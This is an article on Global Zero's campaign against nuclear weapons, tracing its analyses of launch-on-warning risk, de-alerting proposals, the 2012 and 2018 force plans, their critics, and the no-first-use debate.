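# Global Zero on nuclear launch risk, emerging technology and AI

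## The founding of Global Zero and the danger of launch on warning, to 2010

Global Zero was an international campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command systems and former missile launch officer, and Matt Brown, a former secretary of state of Rhode Island, launched it in Paris in December 2008. It suspended operations at the end of 2023, after long-time funders had left the field. About 300 former heads of government, generals, diplomats and other public figures publicly supported the campaign, and commissions of these supporters wrote its policy plans. It also organized students and, by its own count, had more than 175 campus chapters in 29 countries. The Simons Foundation Canada was its principal sponsor for 15 years, according to the foundation's *Global Zero*. Ploughshares Fund, an American arms-control funder, also supported it, according to the fund's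 *Global Zero Announces Step-by-Step Process for Eliminating Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

The idea goes back to the fall of 2006, when Brown was looking for a way to revive the disarmament movement and someone told him to talk to Blair, who was thinking along the same lines. Sleight (2023), in *Remarks for the inaugural Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture*, recalled that the two then spent two years visiting capitals, mostly those of nuclear-armed states, to sign up supporters. They were lucky in January 2007, when Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn, all veterans of the American security establishment, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that nuclear weapons had become an intolerable risk. According to The Economist's *Nuclear endgame* (2011), Blair followed their example and decided that the campaign would ask for steps mainstream politicians could endorse, while keeping zero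 as the goal. Jimmy Carter, Mikhail Gorbachev and Desmond Tutu were among the first backers, according to Scientific American's *No nukes*. Students were harder to recruit. Sleight, who joined the staff in 2013, compared that work to pushing a boulder up a hill, because the public had mostly forgotten the issue.

### How a command system could start a war

Blair served in the US Air Force from 1970 to 1974, partly as a launch control officer for Minuteman, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) kept in an underground silo. He later studied nuclear command and control: the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a government detects a nuclear attack and orders a launch. The system must ensure both that the weapons fire when the president orders it (positive control) and that they never fire otherwise (negative control), and these two requirements are in tension.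 The US president has sole authority over nuclear use and needs no one else's consent.

Deterrence rests on the second strike, meaning retaliation by forces that have survived a nuclear attack. American strategists used to test it by calculating how many missiles, bombers and submarines would be left. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair argued that they had paid too little attention to the network that would have to warn of the attack and coordinate the response, without which the surviving forces could not be ordered to fire.

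The network also has few critical points. In *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018) estimate that about eight high-level command centers could release the codes for unlocking US weapons. Destroying all of them would nearly paralyze the launch crews, although submarine crews have tools on board that could defeat the lock. The locks are meant for negative control. The Air Force and Navy fitted them to bombers in 1970, to Minuteman launch centers in 1977 and to submarines in 1997, and each addition made the survival of a command center more important.

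A president who knows all this has two options. One is to order a launch while the network still works. This is launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before any warhead lands. The other is to authorize senior officers in advance to launch if an attack kills or cuts off the president and the legal successors. According to Blair and colleagues, every Cold War president except John F. Kennedy explicitly delegated authority in this way, and Kennedy left his predecessor's orders in place. The practice ended after the Cold War. Both options strengthen positive control but weaken negative control, because delegation takes the decision away from elected civilians during a nuclear attack and launch on warning depends on the sensors being right. Blair extended this argument into a general theory of inadvertent war, and *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear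 War* (Blair, 1993) located the danger in the command systems of both superpowers.

Blair traced the American launch procedure to the early 1960s, when ballistic missiles cut the warning of an attack to half an hour or less. He said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that planners concluded the country had to be able to respond before incoming missiles wrecked its command and control. The Minuteman missile reflected the Air Force's wish for a force it could launch within minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

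The physicist Frank von Hippel, Blair's longtime collaborator, concluded in a memorial lecture published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2023) that there is no good reason to launch ICBMs on warning. He argued that the United States has submarines that an enemy cannot target at sea, and that they carry more than enough warheads to destroy any attacker. He said the practice persists because every strategic warhead has an assigned target, so the military command sees a lost missile as a gap in the war plan and thinks in terms of "use it or lose it". That explanation best fits counterforce planning, which targets the other side's nuclear forces and so requires hitting them before they leave their silos.

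US officials have disputed the vocabulary. In 2007 Blair disagreed with an American ambassador over the phrase "hair trigger", and Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) quotes him describing the procedure as "going to war by checklist". The Canadian Pugwash Group's *No Launch on Warning* cites a Joint Chiefs of Staff definition from the late 1970s under which "launch under attack", the official term, means a launch after warning and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning. The official term sounds safer because most people take it to mean firing after a warhead has gone off.

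### The minutes available

The 2018 study by Blair and colleagues gives the fullest figures for the launch timeline, which are best read as Blair's estimates. A warhead from a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine about 15. American early-warning crews have three minutes after the first satellite and ground radar reports to say whether North America is under attack. Officers then have to bring the president and senior advisers into an emergency conference and brief the president on the options and their consequences. The president chooses, someone authenticates the choice, and staff format and transmit the order. Each step gets only a few minutes. The missile crews can fire about a minute after receiving a valid order.

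In a Russian ICBM attack, the president would have at most 10 minutes of this time, Blair estimated in The Japan Times (2017). NTI, a nuclear security organization in Washington, puts the limit at 12. A submarine missile would leave less time. Of the 15 minutes available, assessment would take three and the crews would need one, leaving 11 for the conference, briefing, decision and transmission combined, assuming no delay in detecting the launch.

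The president also needs those minutes to evacuate. Blair and colleagues allow about 10 minutes for a safe evacuation from the White House, and a president hurrying to a helicopter cannot easily take part in a secure conference. They propose that the command system move the president first and postpone the question of retaliation. They add that in exercises and real events, officers have frequently failed to connect the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in time. A president might well decide alone, even though the schedule allows time for consultation.

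Russia has even less time. Its president must decide within two to four minutes after ground radars detect incoming missiles or warheads, and senior commanders in Moscow can fire distant silo-based missiles in 20 seconds. The evidence for these numbers is weaker than for the American ones. Blair cited an article of his own and private communications in 1993 with Valery Yarynich, a retired Russian colonel, so some of the information was 25 years old when the study came out.

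A false alarm has to be caught within this window. One night in June 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, was about to wake President Carter to report thousands of incoming Soviet weapons and recommend retaliation when the military canceled the alarm, which a faulty computer chip had caused. *In Support of Zero* (Blair, Brown and Burt, 2011) recounts the episode. In January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a scientific rocket launched from off the coast of Norway. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) extrapolates from that incident to build a minute-by-minute "timeline for a catastrophe."

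People caught the error both times, and a defender of the system could fairly count that in its favor. Blair's answer was that the risk depends on circumstances. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces* (2008), he conceded that both sides ran a somewhat lower risk of launching on a false warning than in the Cold War, because better relations made them readier to disbelieve an alarm. This was true even though Russia's warning system had decayed and become more prone to error. He called the remaining peacetime risk "non-negligible" and expected it to jump in a confrontation, when officers would have more reason to believe an alarm. This seems the most plausible form of the argument, but it rests on judgment, because too few false alarms are on record from nuclear confrontations to measure the risk.

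Blair's remedy was de-alerting, which means making physical or procedural changes so that a weapon takes hours or days to launch instead of minutes. About a third of each side's strategic arsenal stood ready for launch in 2008. Crews could flip a safety switch inside each Minuteman silo, and submarines could go on patrol without the "inverters" that their launch tubes need; either step would add roughly 24 hours. Over one to three years, the two countries could separate warheads from missiles, which would delay a launch by days to weeks. Moving the warheads into depots on land would extend the delay to weeks or months, but Blair urged great caution about this step because a few hidden weapons could then destroy the other side's whole stockpile.

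### The action plan and its reception

On June 29, 2009, a week before Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev met in Moscow, a commission of political and military leaders released the Global Zero Action Plan, the campaign's first major publication. Global Zero (2009) based its case on the growing risks of proliferation and nuclear terrorism. It said little about launch on warning and mentioned de-alerting only in part of one line, among measures to "encourage". The plan's schedule had four phases.

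| Phase | Years | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010–2013 | The US and Russia negotiate cuts to 1,000 warheads each, to take effect by 2018 |
| 2 | 2014–2018 | The US and Russia agree to go to 500 each by 2021; other nuclear-armed states freeze their stockpiles until 2018, then cut in proportion |
| 3 | 2019–2023 | All nuclear-capable countries negotiate and ratify a treaty that halves the 2021 levels by 2025 and reaches zero by 2030 |
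| 4 | 2024–2030 | The nuclear-armed states dismantle every remaining warhead |

The totals covered every warhead, including those in storage. From the second phase on, inspectors could arrive without notice, and governments would submit to a complete audit of warheads, delivery vehicles and materials. The plan was modest as an engineering task. The two big powers had destroyed more than 40,000 warheads in the previous twenty years, and the plan required destroying some 20,000 more in the next twenty. But they would have had to speed up, because 20,000 warheads would take 25 years at their combined 2009 rate of 800 a year.

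The politics were much harder, because every nuclear-armed state had to ratify the second-phase accord and every country capable of building a bomb had to ratify the final treaty. One refusal could stop the process. A news report carried by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center listed Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan as the states that would have to join the second phase. The list did not include North Korea, which had tested its second nuclear device that May. Global Zero added North Korea in a later version of the plan and moved the date for eliminating all nuclear weapons to 2045.

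Participants in the Paris meeting had sent Obama and Medvedev a letter urging them to commit to eliminating nuclear weapons, and on April 1, 2009, the two presidents jointly did so. Obama repeated the commitment in Prague days later. It is hard to tell how much the letter influenced them, since Obama had already endorsed a world without nuclear weapons as a candidate. Both presidents sent encouragement to the campaign's second summit, in Paris in February 2010. Their New START treaty, signed that April, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not change launch-ready postures. Obama's review of nuclear policy, published the same week, rejected de-alerting on the ground that it could tempt an adversary to attack before the other side had finished re-alerting. By 2011 The Economist already considered the timetable optimistic, and noted that some of the campaign's own signatories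 doubted that zero was achievable or even desirable.

### Schelling's objection

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Thomas Schelling (2009), an economist whose work had shaped deterrence theory, asked why anyone should expect a world without nuclear weapons to be safer than a world with some. He started from the fact that disarmament cannot remove the ability to rearm. In his view, a country "has" the bomb if it can produce a given number of weapons on a given schedule, and former nuclear powers could do so quickly. He argued that because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, a responsible government would probably hide some and would have to assume that others had done the same.

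If a major war looked likely, each government would expect the others to rearm and so would rearm as fast as it could. The first to get a few weapons would have reason to use them on the enemy's laboratories and stockpiles, or to demand surrender, before the enemy caught up. Schelling foresaw a dozen countries with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and called the result "a nervous world". Governments would face the same problem that concerned Blair, too little time and an advantage to moving first, but during rearmament rather than at launch.

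In 2011 Josef Joffe and James Davis, two scholars of international relations, raised a version of this objection. Global Zero's founders and Richard Burt, a former US arms negotiator, answered that the surviving knowledge of how to build bombs would deter cheating, because a cheat would face a determined world able to rearm. Long before that, they argued, other countries would detect the program and mass diplomatic, economic and conventional military force against it. They claimed that no country had ever produced enough material for a bomb without foreign intelligence noticing first. Joffe and Davis doubted that the world would be so determined, since it had failed to stop Japan in Manchuria and Italy in Abyssinia.

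The founders' reply is strongest when a single country cheats in peacetime and starts from nothing. Schelling described a major war in which several former nuclear powers race to rearm at once, some with material they never gave up. A record of detecting new production offers little reassurance in that situation.

Schelling also worried about de-alerting existing weapons. Storing a missile apart from its warhead gives an enemy more ways to disable it, because destroying the missile, the warhead or the road between them would be enough. He complained that nobody had properly simulated the logistics before making such proposals. A year later, *Smaller and Safer* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2010) presented simulations. The team, which included Yarynich and a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, ran at least 100 simulations for each set of assumptions.

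They split each country's de-alerted force in two. A "first echelon" of single-warhead silo missiles, equal in number on both sides, could return to readiness in hours. A more varied "second echelon", including submarines and mobile missiles, would take weeks to months. If one side secretly readied its first echelon and struck, it would use up more warheads than it destroyed, and the victim's surviving missiles could hit its cities. In their analysis, an attacker would risk retaliation against more than 100 cities with 1,000 warheads a side, or even 500, so neither side would gain from a race to re-alert. Missile defenses did not change this result at the 1,000-warhead level as long as neither side deployed more than 100 interceptors.

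This answers the Obama administration's objection fairly directly, provided the attacker is rational, as Blair and colleagues acknowledged. It answers Schelling's objection only in part, because the published scenarios cover missile exchanges and leave out the sabotage he also feared. The inputs they listed were the number, accuracy, yield, reliability and vulnerability of the forces. In 1985, Blair had criticized strategists for relying on these same quantities. A de-alerted force needs leaders and communications that can survive a first strike and then direct a recovery lasting hours or months, and comparing missiles cannot establish that they would.

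## Plans for fewer weapons and slower launches, 2012 to 2015

Global Zero's next plan for the American arsenal was a report that James Cartwright, a retired general, presented in May 2012. Cartwright had headed US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, from 2004 to 2007, and retired as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2011. He wrote the report with Richard Burt, a former arms negotiator; Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator who became secretary of defense the next year; Thomas Pickering, a former ambassador to Russia and the United Nations; and Jack Sheehan, a retired general. They proposed cutting the arsenal by 80 percent by 2022 and taking the remaining weapons off alert, according to the Arms Control Association's *Former STRATCOM Head Calls for Cuts*.

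### A force of 900 warheads

Cartwright and Pickering testified before a Senate subcommittee that July, and their testimony was printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Examining the Proper Size of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2013). They argued that the United States still had a force built for the Cold War, although the main risks of nuclear use were now in Northeast Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. The nuclear-armed states in those regions had never joined arms reduction talks. The commissioners estimated that Washington and Moscow would each have to cut to 900 weapons or fewer to bring those states into talks. That was close to the 1,000 in the 2009 Action Plan, but this time the commissioners specified which American weapons would remain.

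| | Deployed | In reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads for 10 Trident submarines | 360 | 360 | 720 |
| Bombs for 18 B-2 bombers | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 450 | 450 | 900 |

The deployed weapons would take 24 to 72 hours to prepare for launch, and the reserve would take weeks or months. The United States would give up its land-based missiles and its tactical weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for a regional war. Cartwright called the force "illustrative" and wanted Russia to make equal cuts under a negotiated agreement.

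Six submarines carrying a total of 270 warheads would be on patrol at any time. The commissioners chose that number because Russian sources had told them that a "decapitating" first strike, one that destroys a country's leadership and command system, would take about 300 American warheads on alert. If Russian leaders no longer feared such a strike, they would have less reason to keep their own missiles ready to launch on warning. But the margin is thin and depends on Russian planners continuing to believe the estimate.

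There were two arguments against the Minuteman missile. The first was that its silos are fixed targets, which adds to the pressure to launch on warning. The major options in the war plan also combine the different forces, so firing Minuteman would mean firing submarine missiles too. The second was that the missiles would have to fly over Russia to reach China, North Korea or Iran from their bases, and Russian officers might mistake them for an attack on Russia.

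General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, rejected the report on the day it came out. He said the country has land-based missiles "so that an adversary has to strike the homeland". A spokesman explained that an enemy could not defeat the United States without a large nuclear attack on the silos, and that it was hard to imagine anyone ordering one. Cartwright and Pickering replied that the best deterrent would ensure that nobody ever struck the homeland. They and Schwartz disagreed over whether hundreds of silos make an attack less likely, because it would have to be so large, or more likely, because they rush the president's decision.

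### How much would survive

At the hearing Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, made the most detailed case against the plan. In 2012 an enemy trying to destroy American nuclear forces on the ground would have had to hit about 455 places, nearly all of them silos, but the commission's plan would reduce that number to about three. A few warheads could then destroy all American nuclear forces except the submarines at sea. Payne estimated that these would be three or four boats carrying 135 to 180 warheads. Mark Schneider, another former Pentagon official, reached the same figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Zero Deterrent?* (2012), reasoning that only four or five of the existing 14 submarines were at sea at any time.

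Their estimate seems too low. According to *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), four or five submarines were on alert within range of their targets, and another four to six were at sea and could go on alert within days. If eight to ten of 14 boats could be at sea, it was reasonable to assume that six of ten could be. Payne's worry about the bases still holds, because the other 630 warheads would be in port, at a bomber base or in storage.

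Cartwright answered that 300 nuclear weapons would be catastrophic for any country. Payne agreed, but said that deterrence over several decades requires varied forces that a president can adapt to unforeseen enemies. Schneider added up the commission's target lists and found that they required 945 warheads, more than its force of 900. The shortfall would matter only if the United States fought Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Syria at once. The Russian list is a bigger problem because it requires 571 warheads, more than twice the number on patrol. After a successful surprise attack, a president could still devastate Russia but could not carry out the commission's targeting plan.

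The commission expected missile defenses and conventional weapons to make up for some of the nuclear cuts, including a new long-range missile that could hit a target anywhere in the world within an hour without flying over Russia. Senator Jon Tester of Montana, whose state has Minuteman silos, asked Cartwright why he had endorsed all three kinds of nuclear force only three years earlier. Cartwright said these alternatives had advanced since then, though he acknowledged the conventional missile was not ready for use. Payne doubted that conventional bombing could replace the nuclear threat. He pointed to the airport at Pristina in Kosovo, where 11 Serbian fighter jets flew out of a tunnel complex hours after NATO stopped bombing in 1999.

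Cartwright and Pickering estimated that their plan would save about $120 billion over 15 years. About $38 billion of that would come from buying 30 new bombers instead of 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cartwright Urges Nuclear Spending Cuts*. Payne called the savings claim "at best a half-truth" because it left out the cost of the new conventional weapons the plan would need.

Allies were another concern. The United States promises to defend more than 30 of them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Payne said leaders in Japan, South Korea and Turkey had talked of finding their own deterrents if that promise weakened. Schneider thought it would be hard to persuade any ally to accept a delay of one to three days before the United States could answer a nuclear attack in kind.

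One of the commission's forecasts has proved too low. Cartwright and Pickering told the senators that even a rapid Chinese buildup was unlikely to produce an arsenal much larger than 250 to 300 warheads. By US estimates, China had more than 600 by 2024.

### Taking weapons off alert

Cartwright also chaired the commission that produced Global Zero's 2015 report on de-alerting. Its members were former generals, admirals, defense ministers and security experts from 12 countries, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, according to The Simons Foundation's *Former Commander of U.S. Nuclear Forces and International Military Experts*. Cartwright and Blair were to present the plan at the United Nations on April 30, 2015, during the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years.

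The plan had two stages. In Global Zero's summary, the United States and Russia would first drop launch on warning from their strategies immediately, take 20 percent of their nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year, and take the rest off within ten years. In the second stage, all nuclear-armed countries would agree not to put their weapons on high alert. For most of them, this would mean continuing their existing practice. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that the United States had about 920 warheads on alert, Russia 890, France 80 and Britain 48, while China, India, Israel and Pakistan probably had none. The commission saw signs that other countries were moving toward high alert and wanted to stop them.

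The method depends on the weapon. A Minuteman silo has a safety switch to protect maintenance workers. Turning a key in it opens a circuit, so a launch command cannot ignite the missile's first stage. The launch officers, several miles away, can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it. To reverse this, two maintenance workers and two guards have to travel to the silo, open the hatch and turn the switch back.

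The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) collects several estimates of how long that would take for the whole force. Blair assumed two teams for every ten missiles and 1.5 hours at each silo, most of it spent waiting for a security plug to open. At that rate, crews could restore all 450 missiles in under 12 hours. In 1994, Strategic Command estimated about four days for 580 missiles. When President George H. W. Bush ordered 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert in 1991, crews switched them off within two days.

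Submarines can go off alert while at sea. American submarines on alert in 2012 could fire 15 minutes after an order, whereas Britain had announced in 1998 that its patrolling submarine would need days. Blair proposed separating warheads from missiles but keeping them close together. Each of 11 submarines would carry unarmed missiles in 11 tubes and their warheads in 11 others. On land, 225 silos would hold missiles and 225 neighboring silos would hold their warheads. Bombers needed no new measures because the United States had taken them off alert in 1991 and would need a few days to load them.

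Kristensen and McKinzie cite this history as evidence that de-alerting is safe. They found that no past reduction in alert levels had proved destabilizing, including NATO's decisions to lengthen the readiness time of its nuclear-capable fighters from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. The record is encouraging, but both powers kept hundreds of missiles on alert throughout, so it cannot show how they would behave in a crisis if none were on alert.

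The simplest measures are hard to verify. Blair acknowledged that inspectors could check a safety switch or a submarine's launch equipment only to a modest degree. Separating warheads is easier to verify, but it makes a few hidden weapons matter more. *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006) instead recommends that the two countries keep their entire forces at low readiness without revealing their actual status, because verifiable de-alerting would probably make an accident more likely. Secrecy would stop an attacker from knowing when the other side was unable to fire, but it would also leave each government unable to prove that it had stood down.

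### The race back to alert

The Obama administration feared that de-alerting could encourage a first strike in a crisis. For example, if both countries had stood down and Russia got some of its missiles ready while many American submarines were still in port, it could destroy a large number of warheads with a few of its own. It would have a strong incentive to do so before the submarines left.

Mel Deaile and Al Mauroni, who worked at an Air Force research center, described a simpler danger in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, a War on the Rocks response to the 2015 report. An adversary that had secretly stayed on alert could destroy America's three bomber bases and two submarine bases with a few weapons. If the silos were on alert, they wrote, it would need more than 500 weapons.

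This comparison treats de-alerting a missile as the same thing as eliminating it. A de-alerted Minuteman is still in its silo, and crews could restore it within hours or days, so an attacker would still have to destroy all 450 silos to be safe from the missiles. The objection is stronger against the commission's full program, which would eventually have eliminated land-based missiles as well.

Blair had addressed the race in 2008, arguing that the existing postures were already prone to "break-neck re-alerting" because both sides would send more submarines to sea and ready more weapons in a crisis. He expected a well-designed de-alerted force to reduce the danger, and the 2010 simulations supported him, provided each side kept enough weapons that the other could not destroy. Kristensen and McKinzie agreed, and added that submarines could provide those weapons without being on alert, as long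 as they were at sea and secure. They cited a Defense Department study that concluded that even a Russian strike on the American leadership could not prevent a devastating response, mainly because of the submarines.

The argument assumes that both countries have such forces, which in 2012 was much truer of the United States than of Russia. Land-based missiles carried more than 85 percent of Russia's alert warheads, mostly on two heavy types with several warheads each. Russia had conducted no submarine patrols in 2002 and still could not keep a submarine at sea continuously. Kristensen and McKinzie accepted that a race would be dangerous where one attacking warhead could destroy many, and they proposed restructuring the forces first. But Russia was then building a new land-based missile that could carry up to six warheads, as well as new submarines. A stand-down could be stable for both sides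 only if Russia relied more on weapons that an enemy could not find.

It also assumes that leaders would see a race as pointless and stay calm while the other side re-alerted. Opponents feared that a de-alerted country would have to take provocative steps earlier in a crisis than one whose missiles were already on alert, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*. An order to re-alert could look like preparation for an attack even if it brought no military advantage. Blair's comparison with existing crisis plans shows that this problem is not new, but the comparison does not solve the problem.

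Deaile and Mauroni argued that the president does not have to decide within minutes because he could wait for clear evidence of an attack. General Robert Kehler, who headed Strategic Command in 2012, likewise said he no longer saw a scenario in which the United States must use its land-based missiles promptly. If they were right, the danger of a rushed launch was smaller than Blair believed, but there was also less need to keep missiles on alert, because a country that can safely wait does not need missiles ready in minutes to retaliate. The remaining reason for speed is mostly to fight a nuclear war, for instance by destroying an enemy's weapons before it can use them. A president would give up this real military advantage under either of Cartwright's plans.

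### What governments adopted

Neither Washington nor Moscow accepted the stand-down. Days after the scheduled UN presentation, the American delegation to the treaty conference rejected the term "hair-trigger" in a statement. Gronlund (2015), in *U.S. Plays Word Games in Statement about Alert Level of Nuclear Weapons*, called the statement misleading because the president could still launch missiles within minutes on warning of an attack. NTI board members backed the commission's call to end prompt launch and suggested that the United States consider giving up one of its three kinds of nuclear force. A working paper submitted to the conference asked nuclear-armed states to report every year on the readiness of their weapons, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

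In 2018 Global Zero was still asking the United States to de-alert and phase out Minuteman. By then official concern had shifted toward Russian and Chinese behavior. In *Findings of the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture*, Creedon and Kyl (2023) told a House committee that this concern led Congress to order a new review of nuclear strategy. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) calls traditional American strategy "fundamentally sound" and recommends new nuclear capabilities to support it.

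The commission's ten-year deadline passed in 2025, and the United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty, the last one limiting the two countries' strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026.

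## Crisis talks, no first use and the alternative posture review, 2017 to 2020

Global Zero kept abolition as its goal after 2015, but in 2017 it turned to preventing near-term nuclear use. Derek Johnson, its executive director, said poor relations between the United States and Russia meant the movement had to ask "what we can do to stop one of these things from going off." Richard Burt thought the public had half forgotten nuclear weapons just as politics was making them more dangerous. President Donald Trump had called for a bigger American arsenal and hinted at a conflict with North Korea. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Experts Team Up to Advise World Leaders on Avoiding Nuclear War* quotes both men and draws on reporting by Politico.

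### The Nuclear Crisis Group

Global Zero launched the Nuclear Crisis Group in Vienna that year to advise Trump and other leaders. Nearly two dozen people from at least eight countries joined, including a former commander of US nuclear forces, a former chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs, the retired admiral who had run India's nuclear forces and two former heads of Chinese military institutes. Russia's former foreign minister and its former chief weapons designer also joined. Many members knew from experience how their governments would handle a nuclear crisis, but none had the authority to commit a government to anything.

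The group worked mainly by publishing recommendations about particular confrontations. In June 2017 its members judged the risk of nuclear use, intended or not, "unacceptably high" (Rozsa, 2017, *Nuclear experts warn of a march to war with North Korea*). They urged Washington to open talks with North Korea, NATO to start military-to-military talks with Russia, and India and Pakistan to set up a nuclear hotline. Trump met Kim Jong Un the next year, though it would be hard to show that the group contributed to this. When the two leaders' Hanoi summit collapsed in February 2019, the group's director, Jon Wolfsthal, called for the negotiations to continue (Common Dreams, 2019).

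In 2018, Blair and colleagues listed four likely flashpoints: Korea, South Asia, the South China Sea, and the region where NATO meets western Russia. The Nuclear Crisis Group published a brief on the NATO-Russia region in 2020, with six contributors from the United States, Russia, Britain and Poland. Global Zero's *Nuclear Crisis Group Releases NATO-Russia Crisis Brief* summarizes their views. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general, wanted measures to prevent force buildups and build confidence at sea around the Baltic. Madelyn Creedon, a former Pentagon official, wanted both sides to have a clearer picture of activity in space and cyberspace, and wanted to remove legal obstacles to contact between the two militaries.

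The contributors disagreed about the main problem. Dmitri Trenin of the Carnegie Moscow Center thought NATO and Russia could go to war only inadvertently, and that the key was therefore to handle incidents well. Łukasz Kulesa, a Polish analyst, was less worried about a clash than about both sides' preference for the status quo over real diplomacy. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was deliberate, and better procedures for handling incidents could have done little about it or the nuclear threats Vladimir Putin made alongside it.

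### A shorter target list

The Trump administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, in February 2018. It kept the option of using nuclear weapons first and called for new low-yield ones. Global Zero released Blair's alternative review, *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, that September as a rebuttal. James Cartwright and Thomas Pickering, who had worked on the 2012 plan, endorsed Blair's review, according to Global Zero.

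Blair and colleagues called the existing strategy "deterrence-plus-warfighting". American planners targeted an enemy's nuclear forces, its leadership and the industries that would sustain a war. The alternative, "deterrence-only", would stop targeting the nuclear forces, mainly because counterforce planning favors striking first or launching on warning. Refineries and government buildings don't move, so a president who threatens only those can wait for better information.

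Blair also thought counterforce could not protect the United States. He estimated that even a surprise American attack would leave Russia with more than 60 mobile missiles carrying about 100 warheads, enough to hit the 100 largest US cities, where 62 million people live. He assumed that 90 missiles would be in the field and about 40 percent of them would be at risk, which leaves 54 rather than 60. The lower number hardly weakens his argument, because a president would be no more willing to lose 80 cities than 100.

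He based his proposed force on a count of aimpoints, the places where planners aim warheads. One aimpoint can cover several targets close together, while a hardened silo may need two warheads.

| Target type | Russia | China | North Korea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces and other weapons of mass destruction | 325 | 85 | 50 | 460 |
| War-sustaining industry | 136 | 136 | 20 | 292 |
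| Leadership | 110 | 33 | 10 | 153 |
| Total | 571 | 254 | 80 | 905 |

Removing the top row leaves 445 aimpoints. Blair assumed that conventional and cyber weapons could cover about 30 percent of them, which leaves about 312 for nuclear weapons. Each new submarine would carry 128 warheads, eight on each of its 16 missiles. Three submarines at sea would have 384 warheads, about 70 more than needed. With two more in port, the fleet of five would carry 640. If planners were unwilling to rely on conventional and cyber weapons, 384 warheads would be 61 too few, and Blair would add a sixth submarine and keep four at sea.

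All the aimpoint figures are Blair's estimates, since the real target lists are secret. As one outside check, he cited a former senior US official with access to intelligence on Russian officers' views, who had told him that destroying 270 targets would deter Russia. The 246 Russian aimpoints left on Blair's list would cover more than 270 targets. But the conversation was private, so nobody else can examine the evidence. Blair thought the true requirement might be much lower, perhaps fewer than a dozen aimpoints. If so, the exact totals matter less to deterrence than to his argument with the Pentagon, which he wanted to win on something like the Pentagon's own terms.

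Dropping counterforce also fixed a problem in the 2012 plan, which had listed Russian targets requiring more than twice as many warheads as were on patrol. The new list was less than half as long. But the 2018 plan put 384 warheads at sea instead of 270, which exceeded the number that Russian officers reportedly thought sufficient for a decapitating strike. Blair proposed to reassure them by keeping every submarine 24 to 72 hours from being ready to fire. Moscow would have to trust a procedure that inspectors can barely check, whereas the number of warheads on patrol under the 2012 plan would itself have offered some reassurance.

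The United States would also retire its 400 land-based missiles within ten years, cancel their replacement, and bring its roughly 180 tactical bombs home from Europe. It would keep 40 bombers in reserve, with 450 warheads in storage. Blair argued that the official program was too big even for a government that wanted to keep counterforce. On the same assumption about conventional and cyber weapons, covering all 905 aimpoints would take seven submarines, but the Navy planned to buy 12.

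### No first use

Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to renounce first strikes, for which a deterrence-only force has little use. They argued that the country would gain nothing by using nuclear weapons first, because its conventional forces could defeat a conventional attack and a nuclear strike would invite retaliation. They also did not expect a small nuclear strike to stay limited. Blair wrote that in his experience and research, American nuclear exercises with Russia as the enemy always escalated to an all-out exchange.

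The larger benefit would come in a crisis. A government that fears a first strike has reason to strike first itself, or to believe a false alarm. A credible American no-first-use pledge would reduce that fear. Blair and colleagues hoped that all nuclear-armed states would eventually sign a no-first-use treaty. This would also help abolition, because states that keep nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons would not need them once the others were gone. China had proposed such a treaty in the early 1990s. The other powers rejected it, though Russia and China then made the pledge to each other.

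Blair and colleagues allowed that first use might make sense, but only if an enemy were carrying out repeated biological attacks from a stockpile that only a nuclear weapon could destroy, and American intelligence about it were very reliable. They thought this too unlikely to justify giving up the benefits of a clear no-first-use pledge.

Some allied leaders feared that the pledge would embolden Russia, China or North Korea to attack with conventional forces. Blair and colleagues replied that a threat to start a nuclear war is not believable when effective conventional options exist, and that other allies worried more about Washington using nuclear weapons too soon. In *Proportionate Deterrence*, George Perkovich and Pranay Vaddi (2021) of the Carnegie Endowment objected that Russia and China would not trust a pledge unless the United States also reduced the forces and missile defenses that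 threaten their arsenals. They warned that a president might use so much political capital on the declaration that too little remained to change the forces. They proposed instead that the United States use nuclear weapons only when nothing else could stop an "existential attack" on itself, its allies or its partners.

The two positions overlap. Blair also thought that a pledge alone would not be enough, so he tied it to lower alert levels and the end of counterforce, and Perkovich and Vaddi wanted to abandon plans for preemptive strikes on Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. They differed over what might happen if the United States and its allies were losing a conventional war, a situation Blair considered almost impossible. Perkovich and Vaddi thought it would be imprudent to rule out a proportionate nuclear response if Russia or China were winning and threatening massive harm to civilians.

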